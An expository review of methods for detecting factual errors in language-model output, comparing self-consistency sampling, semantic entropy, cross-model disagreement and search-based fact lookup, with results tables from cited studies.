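Semantic entropy measures how much the answers disagree and counts the original claim as just one of them, so it doesn't depend on which answer is the odd one out. Suppose a biography gives Michael Bloomberg's birthplace as New York and all three new answers are Boston. The entropy is 0.56. It is also 0.56 if the biography gives Boston, two new answers agree and the third is New York. ConFactCheck's judge would almost certainly flag New York in the first case, but semantic entropy ranks the two biographies as equally suspicious, and both as less suspicious than an even split.

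Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than two simpler checks. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other showed it the regenerated answers first and repeated the question ten times. This second check did slightly better than semantic entropy, but only once the most suspicious 20% of claims had been set aside. The experiment was small, with 45 false claims about 21 people. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates three answers to each of six questions, or 18 new answers per claim and 2,700 in all. Farquhar and colleagues say that most of its errors came from poorly targeted questions.

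### When the answers all look the same

Ten answers can miss rare meanings altogether. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that counting clusters in small samples therefore tends to underestimate the true entropy. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If n answers form k clusters and f of those clusters contain a single answer, one estimate of the total number of meanings is:

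estimated meanings = k × n ÷ (n − f)

If ten answers fall into clusters of six, two, one and one, the estimated number of meanings is 4 × 10 ÷ 8 = 5, which suggests that the sample missed one. McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with another based on how strongly the answers entail one another. On biomedical questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, their correction cut the mean squared error of the entropy from 1.68 to 0.80, with an estimate from 100 answers treated as the true value.

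The species formula cannot help if all ten answers fall into one cluster, because then k is 1 and f is 0. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common, with only one cluster for between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the data set. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven data sets, far below the 0.790 average for the older models. McCabe and colleagues' correction barely changed these scores.

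Some of this failure comes from the clustering rather than the sampling. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of testing for two-way entailment. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure can easily end up in the same group. When they used the degrees of similarity directly, without clusters, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. The answers in these two data sets therefore did vary in an informative way that the clustering had hidden.

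On 200 factual questions about finance and law, however, the same change raised the AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.54, while a score based on the token probabilities of the same ten answers reached 0.72. For short factual questions like these, which are close to what ConFactCheck asks, the probabilities contained a signal that was missing from the wording of the answers.

Sampling temperature also matters. *HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy for Mistral models and found that even more of the hallucinations looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. A sampling check run at low temperature therefore loses much of the variation it needs.

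### Comparing separate facts across samples

SelfCheckGPT gives each sentence one score, so a reader still has to work out which part of a suspicious sentence is wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) also uses random samples but scores individual facts. It represents each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A collection of such triples is called a knowledge graph.

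A language model first lists the people, places and other entities in the original text, then the relations between them, and finally the triples in each sentence. In two of the three variants, it also extracts triples from every sample, using the same vocabulary of entities and relations so that identical facts have identical forms. The simplest score is one minus the share of samples whose graph contains the fact:

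fact score = 1 − (samples containing the triple ÷ all samples)

A fact that appears in 5 of 20 samples scores 0.75. The second variant uses a language model to check whether each sample's graph supports the fact, which allows for differences in wording. The third compares the triple with each sample's text instead of its graph.

Sawczyn and colleagues tested the method on the biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study, using Llama 3.1 70B for extraction and comparison. GPT-4o labelled 5,488 facts as true or false by checking them against Wikipedia.

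| Method | AUC-PR for facts | AUC-PR for sentences |
|---|---|---|
| FactSelfCheck, comparing facts with text | 0.934 | 0.925 |
| FactSelfCheck, judging graphs with a language model | 0.923 | 0.918 |
| FactSelfCheck, counting identical triples | 0.880 | 0.885 |
| SelfCheckGPT, judge variant | 0.862 | 0.936 |
| Random scores | 0.658 | 0.730 |

SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so each fact simply received the score of the sentence it came from. This put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage on facts and explains its lower result there. It remained slightly ahead at scoring sentences, the task it was built for. The best variant of FactSelfCheck doesn't build graphs of the samples, so its advantage on these biographies came from isolating the facts in the original text. On a second data set, with questions from many fields, the variant that counts identical triples did best, scoring 0.485 on sentences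 against 0.469 for SelfCheckGPT.

Knowing which fact is suspicious also helps with corrections. When GPT-4o rewrote the biographies from memory without a list of errors, 23% of its sentences were factual. The share rose to 25% with a list of suspicious sentences (a relative gain of 10.6%) and to 31% with a list of suspicious facts (a relative gain of 35.5%). Even with the list of facts, 64% of the sentences were wrong, so detecting an error did not usually enable the model to fix it.

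### Whole texts or separate questions

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to regenerate a claim. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote biographies and short texts on science and geography. One method checked each claim against ten new versions of the whole text. The other turned each claim into a question, had the model answer it six times and measured whether the answers agreed.

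Checking against whole texts outperformed the question method in all ten combinations of model and data set, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.79 versus 0.56 to 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues attribute much of the gap to claims that can't be turned into a question with a single right answer.

This result is evidence against asking separate questions, but it doesn't test ConFactCheck, which compares the new answers with the original claim. The question method compared the new answers only with one another. If a biography said Bloomberg was born in New York and all six answers were Boston, the method would find perfect agreement.

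Omissions were also useful. A sample can count in a claim's favour only if it entails the claim, or whenever it doesn't contradict the claim. The stricter rule did better in all ten combinations. A claim that most versions of a text leave out was apparently more likely to be false, so treating omissions as a lack of support helps on average, even though it counts against the chemist's true birthplace in SelfCheckGPT.

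A few samples give most of the benefit. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC for whole texts by about 0.05 to 0.07, while samples beyond the fifth typically added less than 0.01. Similarly, Manakul and colleagues found that the judge variant's scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.76 with human scores when it used four samples and 0.78 when it used 20. Comparisons that run SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples therefore overstate how much computation sampling needs. Even with 20 samples, in Gupta and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 on NQ Open, SelfCheckGPT took 13.4 seconds per question, compared with 9.5 seconds for ConFactCheck.

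For long texts, sampling can require fewer calls than asking about each claim separately. A text with 25 claims needs five new versions and one call to extract the claims, after which a small entailment model makes 125 quick comparisons. ConFactCheck would need 25 answers and a call to the judge, and Bouchard and colleagues' question method would need 176 calls. But call counts are only a rough guide to cost, because each sample is as long as the original text, while ConFactCheck's answers are only a few words.

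### What one answer and many answers can reveal

Suppose the original text contains a false answer that the model gives with probability p at temperature 1, and no other answer is as likely. If the model is asked again with greedy decoding, it repeats the false answer, at least when that answer is a single token, so the check finds a match. If it is instead sampled n times at temperature 1, the chance that at least one sample differs from the false answer is 1 − pⁿ.

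| Probability of the false answer | One greedy answer | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 5% | 18% |

The same formula applies to true answers, so the case for sampling is weaker than the table suggests. If the model gives a true answer with probability 0.9, at least one of 20 samples will disagree with it 88% of the time. *SAC3* (2023) describes a case in which ChatGPT answered a question about senators correctly at temperature 0 and then gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. A sampling check would flag the correct answer, which a greedy check would accept.

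One sample that differs from the original answer is weak evidence that the answer is false. The share of samples that differ is more useful because it estimates how much probability the model gives to other answers. That share separates true answers from false ones only if the model tends to give other answers more probability when its original answer is false.

Three cases show what each kind of check can distinguish. The last two columns give the values that a very large number of samples would approach.

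| Case | Model's probabilities | Answer in the original | Greedy check | Samples that differ | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 0.9, 0.1 | the 0.9 answer | match | 10% | 0.33 |
| Unlucky draw | 0.9, 0.1 | the 0.1 answer | mismatch | 90% | 0.33 |
| Best guess | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | the 0.4 answer | match | 60% | 1.33 |

Comparing each sample with the original answer, as SelfCheckGPT does, distinguishes unlucky draws, best guesses and confident answers from one another. A greedy check can separate only unlucky draws from confident answers, and semantic entropy can separate only best guesses from them.

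Token probabilities can supply some of the information missing from the greedy text. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that OpenAI's API and similar systems typically report probabilities at temperature 1, even when they generate text at a lower temperature. In the bridge example, one greedy answer could then show that "1931" had a probability of 0.5, without 20 samples to estimate it. This is simplest when the answer is a single token. When a model can express the same fact in many ways, the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the fact. Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning avoids that problem.

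A greedy check catches unlucky draws, which are rare when the original text is generated at a low temperature. Gupta and colleagues generated their question-answering originals at temperature 1, which therefore favours their method. But Manakul and colleagues used temperature 0 for their main passages, and Farquhar and colleagues scored answers generated at 0.1.

A reworded question can still expose an error in such a text. SAC3 asks several paraphrases of a question and checks whether the answers agree. ConFactCheck's success on the GPT-3 biographies must come from its new questions or from the different answering models, because the passages were generated without random sampling.

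*IUQ* (2026) combines the two approaches for long texts. It compares claims across samples and has a second model write a short question about each claim. The first model answers each question without seeing the surrounding text, because models sometimes invent facts to stay consistent with what they have already written.

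## The case for evidence from outside the model

Regenerating a fact once and sampling it many times both test whether a model's answers match. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that existing detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, these checks will miss the error no matter how often they are repeated.

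Collecting more signals from the same model doesn't solve this. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 31 measures of uncertainty from about 30 runs of a single model, Mistral 7B. Its AUROC was 0.81 on seven question sets together but only 0.56 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. They found that Mistral consistently invented answers to these questions instead of declining, so it showed no uncertainty for the classifier to detect.

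Critics of self-checking therefore want evidence from somewhere else. Some put the question to another model, and others look the fact up.

### Rewording the question and changing the model

The main example in *SAC3* is the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" GPT-3.5 wrongly answered no, giving 7 and 13 as factors, and repeated the error when asked again. It answered correctly when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one. A second model answered the original question correctly.

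SAC3 turns this into a procedure. A language model rewords the question, ten times in the experiments, and discards any version whose meaning has changed. The first model and a second model then answer each version. A judge compares whole question-and-answer pairs rather than answers alone, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. The final score adds up three kinds of disagreement with the original answer:

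SAC3 score = Q + λ × (M + QM)

Q is the share of the first model's answers to the reworded questions that disagree with the original answer. M is the same share for the second model's answers to the original question, and QM is the share for its answers to the reworded ones. The weight λ reflects how much the user trusts the second model.

The paper tests these components on GPT-3.5's answers to 250 questions from HotpotQA and 250 from NQ Open, and scores them by AUROC. The second models are Falcon 7B and Guanaco 33B, both open.

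| Check | HotpotQA | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same model, ten samples | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Reworded questions, same model | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model, Falcon 7B | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Second model, Guanaco 33B | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Reworded questions and Guanaco combined | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording the question helped on both HotpotQA and NQ Open. Changing the model to Guanaco helped further on HotpotQA but did worse than rewording alone on NQ Open, where GPT-3.5 was more competitive than Guanaco.

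Checking with a second model also works only if that model answers the question. In another test, every answer falsely claimed that a US senator from a given state had attended a given college. Asking GPT-3.5 a reworded question caught 97% of these false answers. Using Falcon as the second model caught 21%, and using Guanaco caught 46%, because they often declined to answer. The test contained no true answers, so it can't show how often each check would wrongly flag one.

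### Changing the model in ConFactCheck

Gupta and colleagues compared ConFactCheck with SAC3, but they ran only the part of SAC3 that rewords questions, with two rewordings. Their results therefore don't show how ConFactCheck compares with SAC3 when SAC3 uses its second model. They did test a second model within ConFactCheck, by having Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B regenerate each other's facts, and reported the scores as AUC-PR.

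| Model that wrote the text | Model that regenerated the facts | NQ Open | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Self-checking did slightly better in three of the four comparisons, which suggests that an outside view is not always better than a model's own.

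But two models with similar average accuracy can judge individual facts differently. A second model can catch errors that the first one repeats, and it can also raise false alarms about facts that only the first one has learned. In the invented example below, 40 of 100 facts are false. The two models make the same number of correct judgments, but they have only 18 caught errors and 4 false alarms in common.

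| Who regenerates the facts | False facts flagged (of 40) | True facts flagged (of 60) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 24 | 6 | 78 |
| Second model | 30 | 12 | 78 |
| Both, with a flag from either | 36 | 14 | 82 |

Using both models helps here, but replacing the first with the second does not. Gupta and colleagues tested only the replacement, so their results don't show whether using both would improve ConFactCheck.

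Some evidence suggests that this method misses different errors in different models. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sorted cases by how easily comparing samples could expose an error. The hard group made up 16% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, and the same prompt was often hard for one model and easy for another.

### When a second opinion helps

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a comparison close to ConFactCheck's. They took one greedy answer from each of two models and checked whether the answers matched as text. They compared this check with semantic entropy from ten samples of the first model.

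The second model's single answer had an AUROC of 0.76 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 0.61 for the ten samples. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.90 and 0.73. On trivia questions answered from memory, which are the closest to ConFactCheck's, the single answer did slightly worse, with 0.79 compared with 0.80. In all of these pairs, the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first, so some of the benefit may come from asking a better model rather than a different one.

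Their own method is cheaper still, because the second model doesn't write anything. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and the method measures how improbable each token of the answer is to it:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the answer's tokens)

Here p is the probability that the second model gives to a token. In their example, the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. If "1942" is a single token and the second model gives it a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 50. At a probability of 0.8, it would be 1.25. A correct answer in unusual words can also get a high perplexity, but judging answers by meaning would reduce this risk.

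The signal failed when the two models had similar gaps. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were almost equally accurate on trivia questions that came with a supporting passage. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own token entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana never used a weaker model to check a stronger one, so their experiments don't show whether a small open model could check a leading commercial one.

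Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine the two kinds of evidence instead of choosing between them. They measure how similar a model's answers are to one another and how similar they are to other models' answers:

extra uncertainty = similarity to its own answers − similarity to other models' answers

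Suppose a model always says Michael Bloomberg was born in New York, and the similarity between two answers is 1 if they name the same city and 0 if they don't. Sampling that model repeatedly shows no uncertainty. If the other models all answer Boston, the extra uncertainty is 1 − 0 = 1, and if they all answer New York, it is 0.

Disagreement between models can be added to the uncertainty measured from one model's own samples. In experiments with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, this sum separated wrong answers from right ones better than self-consistency did. Both methods used ten answers, with the sum taking two from each of five models and self-consistency taking ten from one. Disagreement between models was most informative where a model was most consistent with itself. Even among the most self-consistent 5% of answers, models disagreed significantly more on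 the wrong ones than on the right ones.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate the best score that any hallucination detector could get using only a model's agreement with itself. Existing methods were close to that ceiling. Adding a second model raised the ceiling, in some cases even when the second model was weaker than the first.

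To save money, Xue and colleagues call the second model only when the first one's samples agree moderately. They accept answers with strong agreement and reject those with strong disagreement. Hamidieh and colleagues object that a second model is most useful when agreement is strong. If the first model repeats the same error across its samples, Xue and colleagues' method would accept the error without calling the second model. Xue and colleagues' rule makes sense for getting a good average score on a fixed budget, but not for catching confident errors.

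Adding more models has limits too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reveal which one. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

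Multiple-choice tests probably overstate this problem for fact-checking because they offer only a few wrong options. Two models that get a date wrong can easily give different years. But votes from models that learned from similar text are still not independent evidence, and the Colombian study recommends better models or outside sources rather than consensus.

### Looking facts up

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for checking long texts against a source. It measures the share of a text's atomic facts that a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports, and Dhuliawala and colleagues used it for their biographies. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) explains that a language model judges this support with the help of retrieved text. ConFactCheck also checks small facts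 separately, but against a model's memory instead of a source.

Wei and colleagues extended lookup to the open web in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. A language model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone and checks whether it is relevant to the question. The model then writes Google queries one after another and decides whether the results support the fact. In *EAVer* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 calls for each relevant fact, eight to a language model and five to the search engine.

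Later systems are designed to search less. According to *DeepFact* (2026), FIRE (2025) either gives a verdict or writes another query, and stops when it is confident. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore (2025) as gathering evidence for whole sentences, then extracting and judging all the claims in roughly one pass.

In EAVer, one model manages the whole process. It lists the claims in a text, groups those about the same person or event, and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it judges the group from memory. Otherwise it runs a search and writes a short summary of the evidence, which it can reuse for related claims. Zheng and colleagues trained the model on 1,447 worked examples that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote with access to the correct labels.

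The table shows two scores, both as percentages. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for supported claims and another for unsupported claims, then averages the two. The false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that a system accepts, so lower is better. Set A is the VeriFastScore test data, and set B is FaStFact-Bench, which people labelled.

| System | Searches per text | Macro-F1, A | Macro-F1, B | False support, A | False support, B |
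|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 74.2 | 61.5 |
| FActScore with GPT-4.1 | 35.9 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 47.4 |
| SAFE with GPT-4.1 | 106.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, no search | 0 | 49.5 | 54.3 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| EAVer with Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 41.6 | 35.9 |

Systems that used search did not always judge claims better than GPT-4.1 did without it. FActScore accepted fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1, but its macro-F1 on set B was lower, and SAFE did worse than GPT-4.1 on set B by both measures. These comparisons are rough, because each system extracts its own claims and Zheng and colleagues scored only those that matched the labelled ones. EAVer had the highest macro-F1 on both sets and used far fewer searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

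The rows without search don't show how regeneration would perform. Those models read the text and judged its claims directly, and the high false support rates suggest that they tended to accept the claims they were shown. Zheng and colleagues did not test ConFactCheck, which doesn't show the claim to the answering model.

### One claim under both methods

Gupta and colleagues give a real example of a false claim. An answer correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House, but added that it "was constructed in 1952". Construction lasted from 1871 to 1888.

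ConFactCheck would first replace "This building" with the building's name, then mark "1952" as a key fact and ask a question such as "When was the Eisenhower Executive Office Building constructed?" In the reported case, it flagged the year. The dataset's question asked only for the building's name, so the whole answer was labeled correct and the test counted the flag as a mistake.

A lookup system would turn the sentence into a claim about the named building and search for its history. A page with the construction dates would contradict 1952 and give the reader something to cite. The system would need to recognise that "State, War, and Navy Building" is an earlier name for the same place.

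The methods differ more clearly when the model's memory or the search fails. The table compares the false claim with a version that gives the true dates.

| Claim | Situation | Regeneration | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | The model recalls the true dates and a good page exists | flags it | flags it |
| 1952 | The model answers 1952 every time | accepts it | flags it if the search finds a good page |
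| 1871–1888 | The model misremembers the dates | flags it wrongly | accepts it if the search finds a good page |
| 1871–1888 | The search finds nothing useful | accepts it if the model recalls the dates | marks it unsupported |

Lookup can correct the second and third cases because a page about the building doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Regeneration does better in the last case, where "unsupported" means only that the search found no support. A user who reads "unsupported" as "false" would reject a true statement.

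### The reply from those who prefer regeneration

A user may have no outside source to consult. Bera and colleagues note that retrieval is limited because a source may omit the fact or be out of date. The source may also be wrong, and a system that trusts it will then reject a correct claim.

Another objection is that checking claims against outside evidence can take many more calls. At its maximum of 13 calls per claim, SAFE could need 325 calls, including 125 searches, for a text with 25 relevant claims. ConFactCheck would need 26 if each claim contained one key fact. EAVer averaged about three searches per text, which weakens this objection, but it has to be trained first.

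After finding the right page, the model also has to read it correctly. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize, but it was presented in 1922, so a search may return pages that mention both years. EAVer judged 85% of claims correctly when its confidence was high, 80% when it was low and only 67% when it was in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims in the middle group look familiar enough to prompt broad searches, whose results don't settle the question.

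More searching can make the verdicts worse. When Zheng and colleagues removed the step that uses confidence to decide whether to search, searches on set B rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per text, while macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2. The drop is small, but it doesn't support having a system look up everything.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined answers that models wrote after up to three rounds of retrieval. A language model judged every claim to be supported in only 56% to 76% of the answers, depending on the model and the questions. They then removed claims that were less closely related to the retrieved documents, aiming for 95% of answers to contain no unsupported claims. They reached that target but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. About half or more of the answers ended up empty, and these counted as fully supported.

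Their experiment used 60 questions from each of three sets and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. It tested writing from documents rather than checking a finished text, but a lookup system also relies on a model to connect a claim with a passage. Ganesh and Shokri likewise found that retrieval helps overall but can introduce new inconsistencies.

The case for lookup is strongest when an error would do serious harm and a reliable public record exists. For example, the police report cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that either club's list of results could have shown never took place. Lookup is also the natural choice for events after a model's training, which the model can't recall however often someone asks.

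Regeneration is most useful for well-known facts, for amounts of text too large to justify paying for a search on every claim, and when no suitable source is available. A second model is worth adding when it is about as capable as the first and comes from a different developer, especially if the user is worried about confident errors. A model that knows much less is a poor choice because many of its disagreements will be its own mistakes.

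Users can also use a consistency check to choose which claims to look up. If they search only for claims whose answers don't match, they can confirm true facts that the model merely failed to recall, but they will miss errors that the model repeats consistently. To catch those, they also have to look up some of the claims whose answers match.

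## Does a fact that the model repeats tend to be true?

Every consistency check relies on a model repeating the facts it has learned and usually changing its answer when it has made something up. Either assumption can fail without the other. The check raises a false alarm when the model doesn't repeat a fact it has learned, and it misses an error when the model repeats something false.

How much a match is worth depends on how often each kind of fact recurs:

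odds that a fact is true after a match = odds before × (share of true facts that recur ÷ share of false facts that recur)

Suppose 70% of the facts in a text are true. If 90% of the true facts recur when the model is asked again but only 30% of the false ones do, a match triples the odds that a fact is true from 7:3 to 7:1, which raises the probability to 87.5%. A mismatch lowers it to 25%. But if 90% of the false facts recur too, a match leaves the probability at 70%.

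### True answers that come and go

People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for errors that a language model makes under one wording of a question but can avoid under another.

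The researchers reworded each question 30 times without adding hints, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If the model got the original question wrong but answered any variation correctly, they counted the error as a semantic illusion. For the median question of this kind, a Gemma model gave the right answer to only 17% of the rewordings and a Llama model to 13%. The figures cover only questions that the model first answered wrong, so they don't describe known facts in general. But they suggest that a model can have learned a fact and still fail to give it most of the time.

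Some of these right answers may be lucky guesses. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly would be right at least once in 30 independent tries 96% of the time, and this test would count that as accessible knowledge.

Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if no variation produces the right answer or any expression of doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change from one sample to the next.

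ConFactCheck turns each fact into a new question, so it can benefit from this sensitivity to wording. If the original text contains a semantic illusion, the model may answer the new question correctly, which exposes the error. But the new question can also cause a semantic illusion, and then the check flags a true statement.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi measured how often answers change with the prompt, for instance when multiple-choice options are reordered. On the medical questions of Med-HALT, three older open models (GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Bloom) had an accuracy of 28% to 29% with every prompt, even though each model changed its answer to at least half of the questions.

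The same three models changed far fewer answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods. GPT-NeoX gave the same answer under every prompt to 77% of the questions, although its average accuracy was only 20%. Even if all its correct answers were among the stable ones, about three-quarters of the stable answers would be false. The figures for Pythia and Bloom are similar. TruthfulQA collects questions that models tend to get wrong, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary text, but they show that a repeated answer is usually false on some subjects.

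### Errors that come back unchanged

Farquhar and colleagues claimed only that semantic entropy detects confabulations. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors that a model repeats "stubborn" and notes that a method based on disagreement will misclassify them as facts.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong, they called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent if any sample differed. This definition of self-consistency is strict, because an answer that a model gives 95% of the time at temperature 0.5 has only a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples.

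Nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, were tested on science questions and trivia. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the wrong answer changes when the question is asked again. The number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

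Tan and colleagues then compared how well several detectors find the two kinds of error. For each kind, they built a test set with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and the two sets of questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
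| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on two models' hidden states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. The researchers selected errors that had kept the same meaning across 15 samples, then computed semantic entropy from ten samples at the same temperature, so there was very little variation left to measure. Some correct answers do vary, which explains how a score can fall below 0.5.

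The poor result for token probabilities is more informative, because probabilities aren't part of the definition. It also suggests that ConFactCheck's confidence test may miss repeated errors, because a model tends to give a high probability to an error it repeats 16 times.

Darshan and colleagues tried to avoid the circularity. They sampled three answers per question and separated errors where one repeated answer dominated from errors where the answers varied. For example, one model answered baseball all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, but Noto is a footballer.

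A score based on agreement between the samples had an AUC of 0.34 to 0.55 on the repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on the others. The paper warns that this gap is partly built into the definition, so it also measures how much the full responses differed in wording and in meaning. The gap was 0.35 to 0.46 for the agreement score, 0.13 to 0.29 for wording, and 0.08 to 0.26 for meaning. It remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect, but the agreement score exaggerates the difference.

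How many errors count as repeated also depends on the rule for deciding whether two answers match. For Qwen2.5 7B, between 59% and 77% of errors counted as repeated when the answers only had to have enough words in common, but only between 23% and 42% did when each answer had to entail the other.

### Reading another model's hidden states

The last row of the table above is Tan and colleagues' remedy. A second model receives the question and the first model's answer, but doesn't write anything. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled answers, turns the second model's activations, also known as hidden states, into an error score. Another probe does the same with the first model's hidden states, and the method combines the two:

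final score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

The weight λ is the value that works best on a validation set. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the smaller Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879.

The large Llama's probe alone reached 0.874, so most of the improvement didn't require access to Qwen's hidden states. The same approach might work on text from a commercial model that exposes only its answers. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, and someone would still have to collect labelled answers to train the probe.

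A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. On questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But this figure comes from a single pair of models, and the Llama model is five times as large, so the overlap may be low because Llama answered more of the questions correctly.

*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, provides some evidence on newer closed models by measuring how often two models hallucinated on the same question. The overlap between GPT-5 and another model was often below 35%, while the overlap between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet was 61.6%. These figures include questions on which the two models gave different wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 9.6%. They do suggest that a model from the same family is a poor choice for checking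 an answer.

### How post-training makes errors more confident

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from widespread misconceptions in the training text or from biases from the supervised training that follows, but they leave the question open. An example from Ganesh and colleagues is consistent with the second explanation. On an exam question about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, the basic version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options appeared in a different order. The version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which is wrong and has known risks in pregnancy.

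Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined this difference on a much larger scale. They compared five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, the stages that turn a model that only imitates text into an assistant. At temperature 0, the models answered 22,267 trivia questions and questions about particular people, places and works. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

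The last two columns of the table follow from their counts of right and wrong confident answers.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Confident answers wrong, before | Confident answers wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
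| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Most confident answers were still right, but in three of the models about a quarter were wrong. Two annotators examined 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were plainly false, such as a claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

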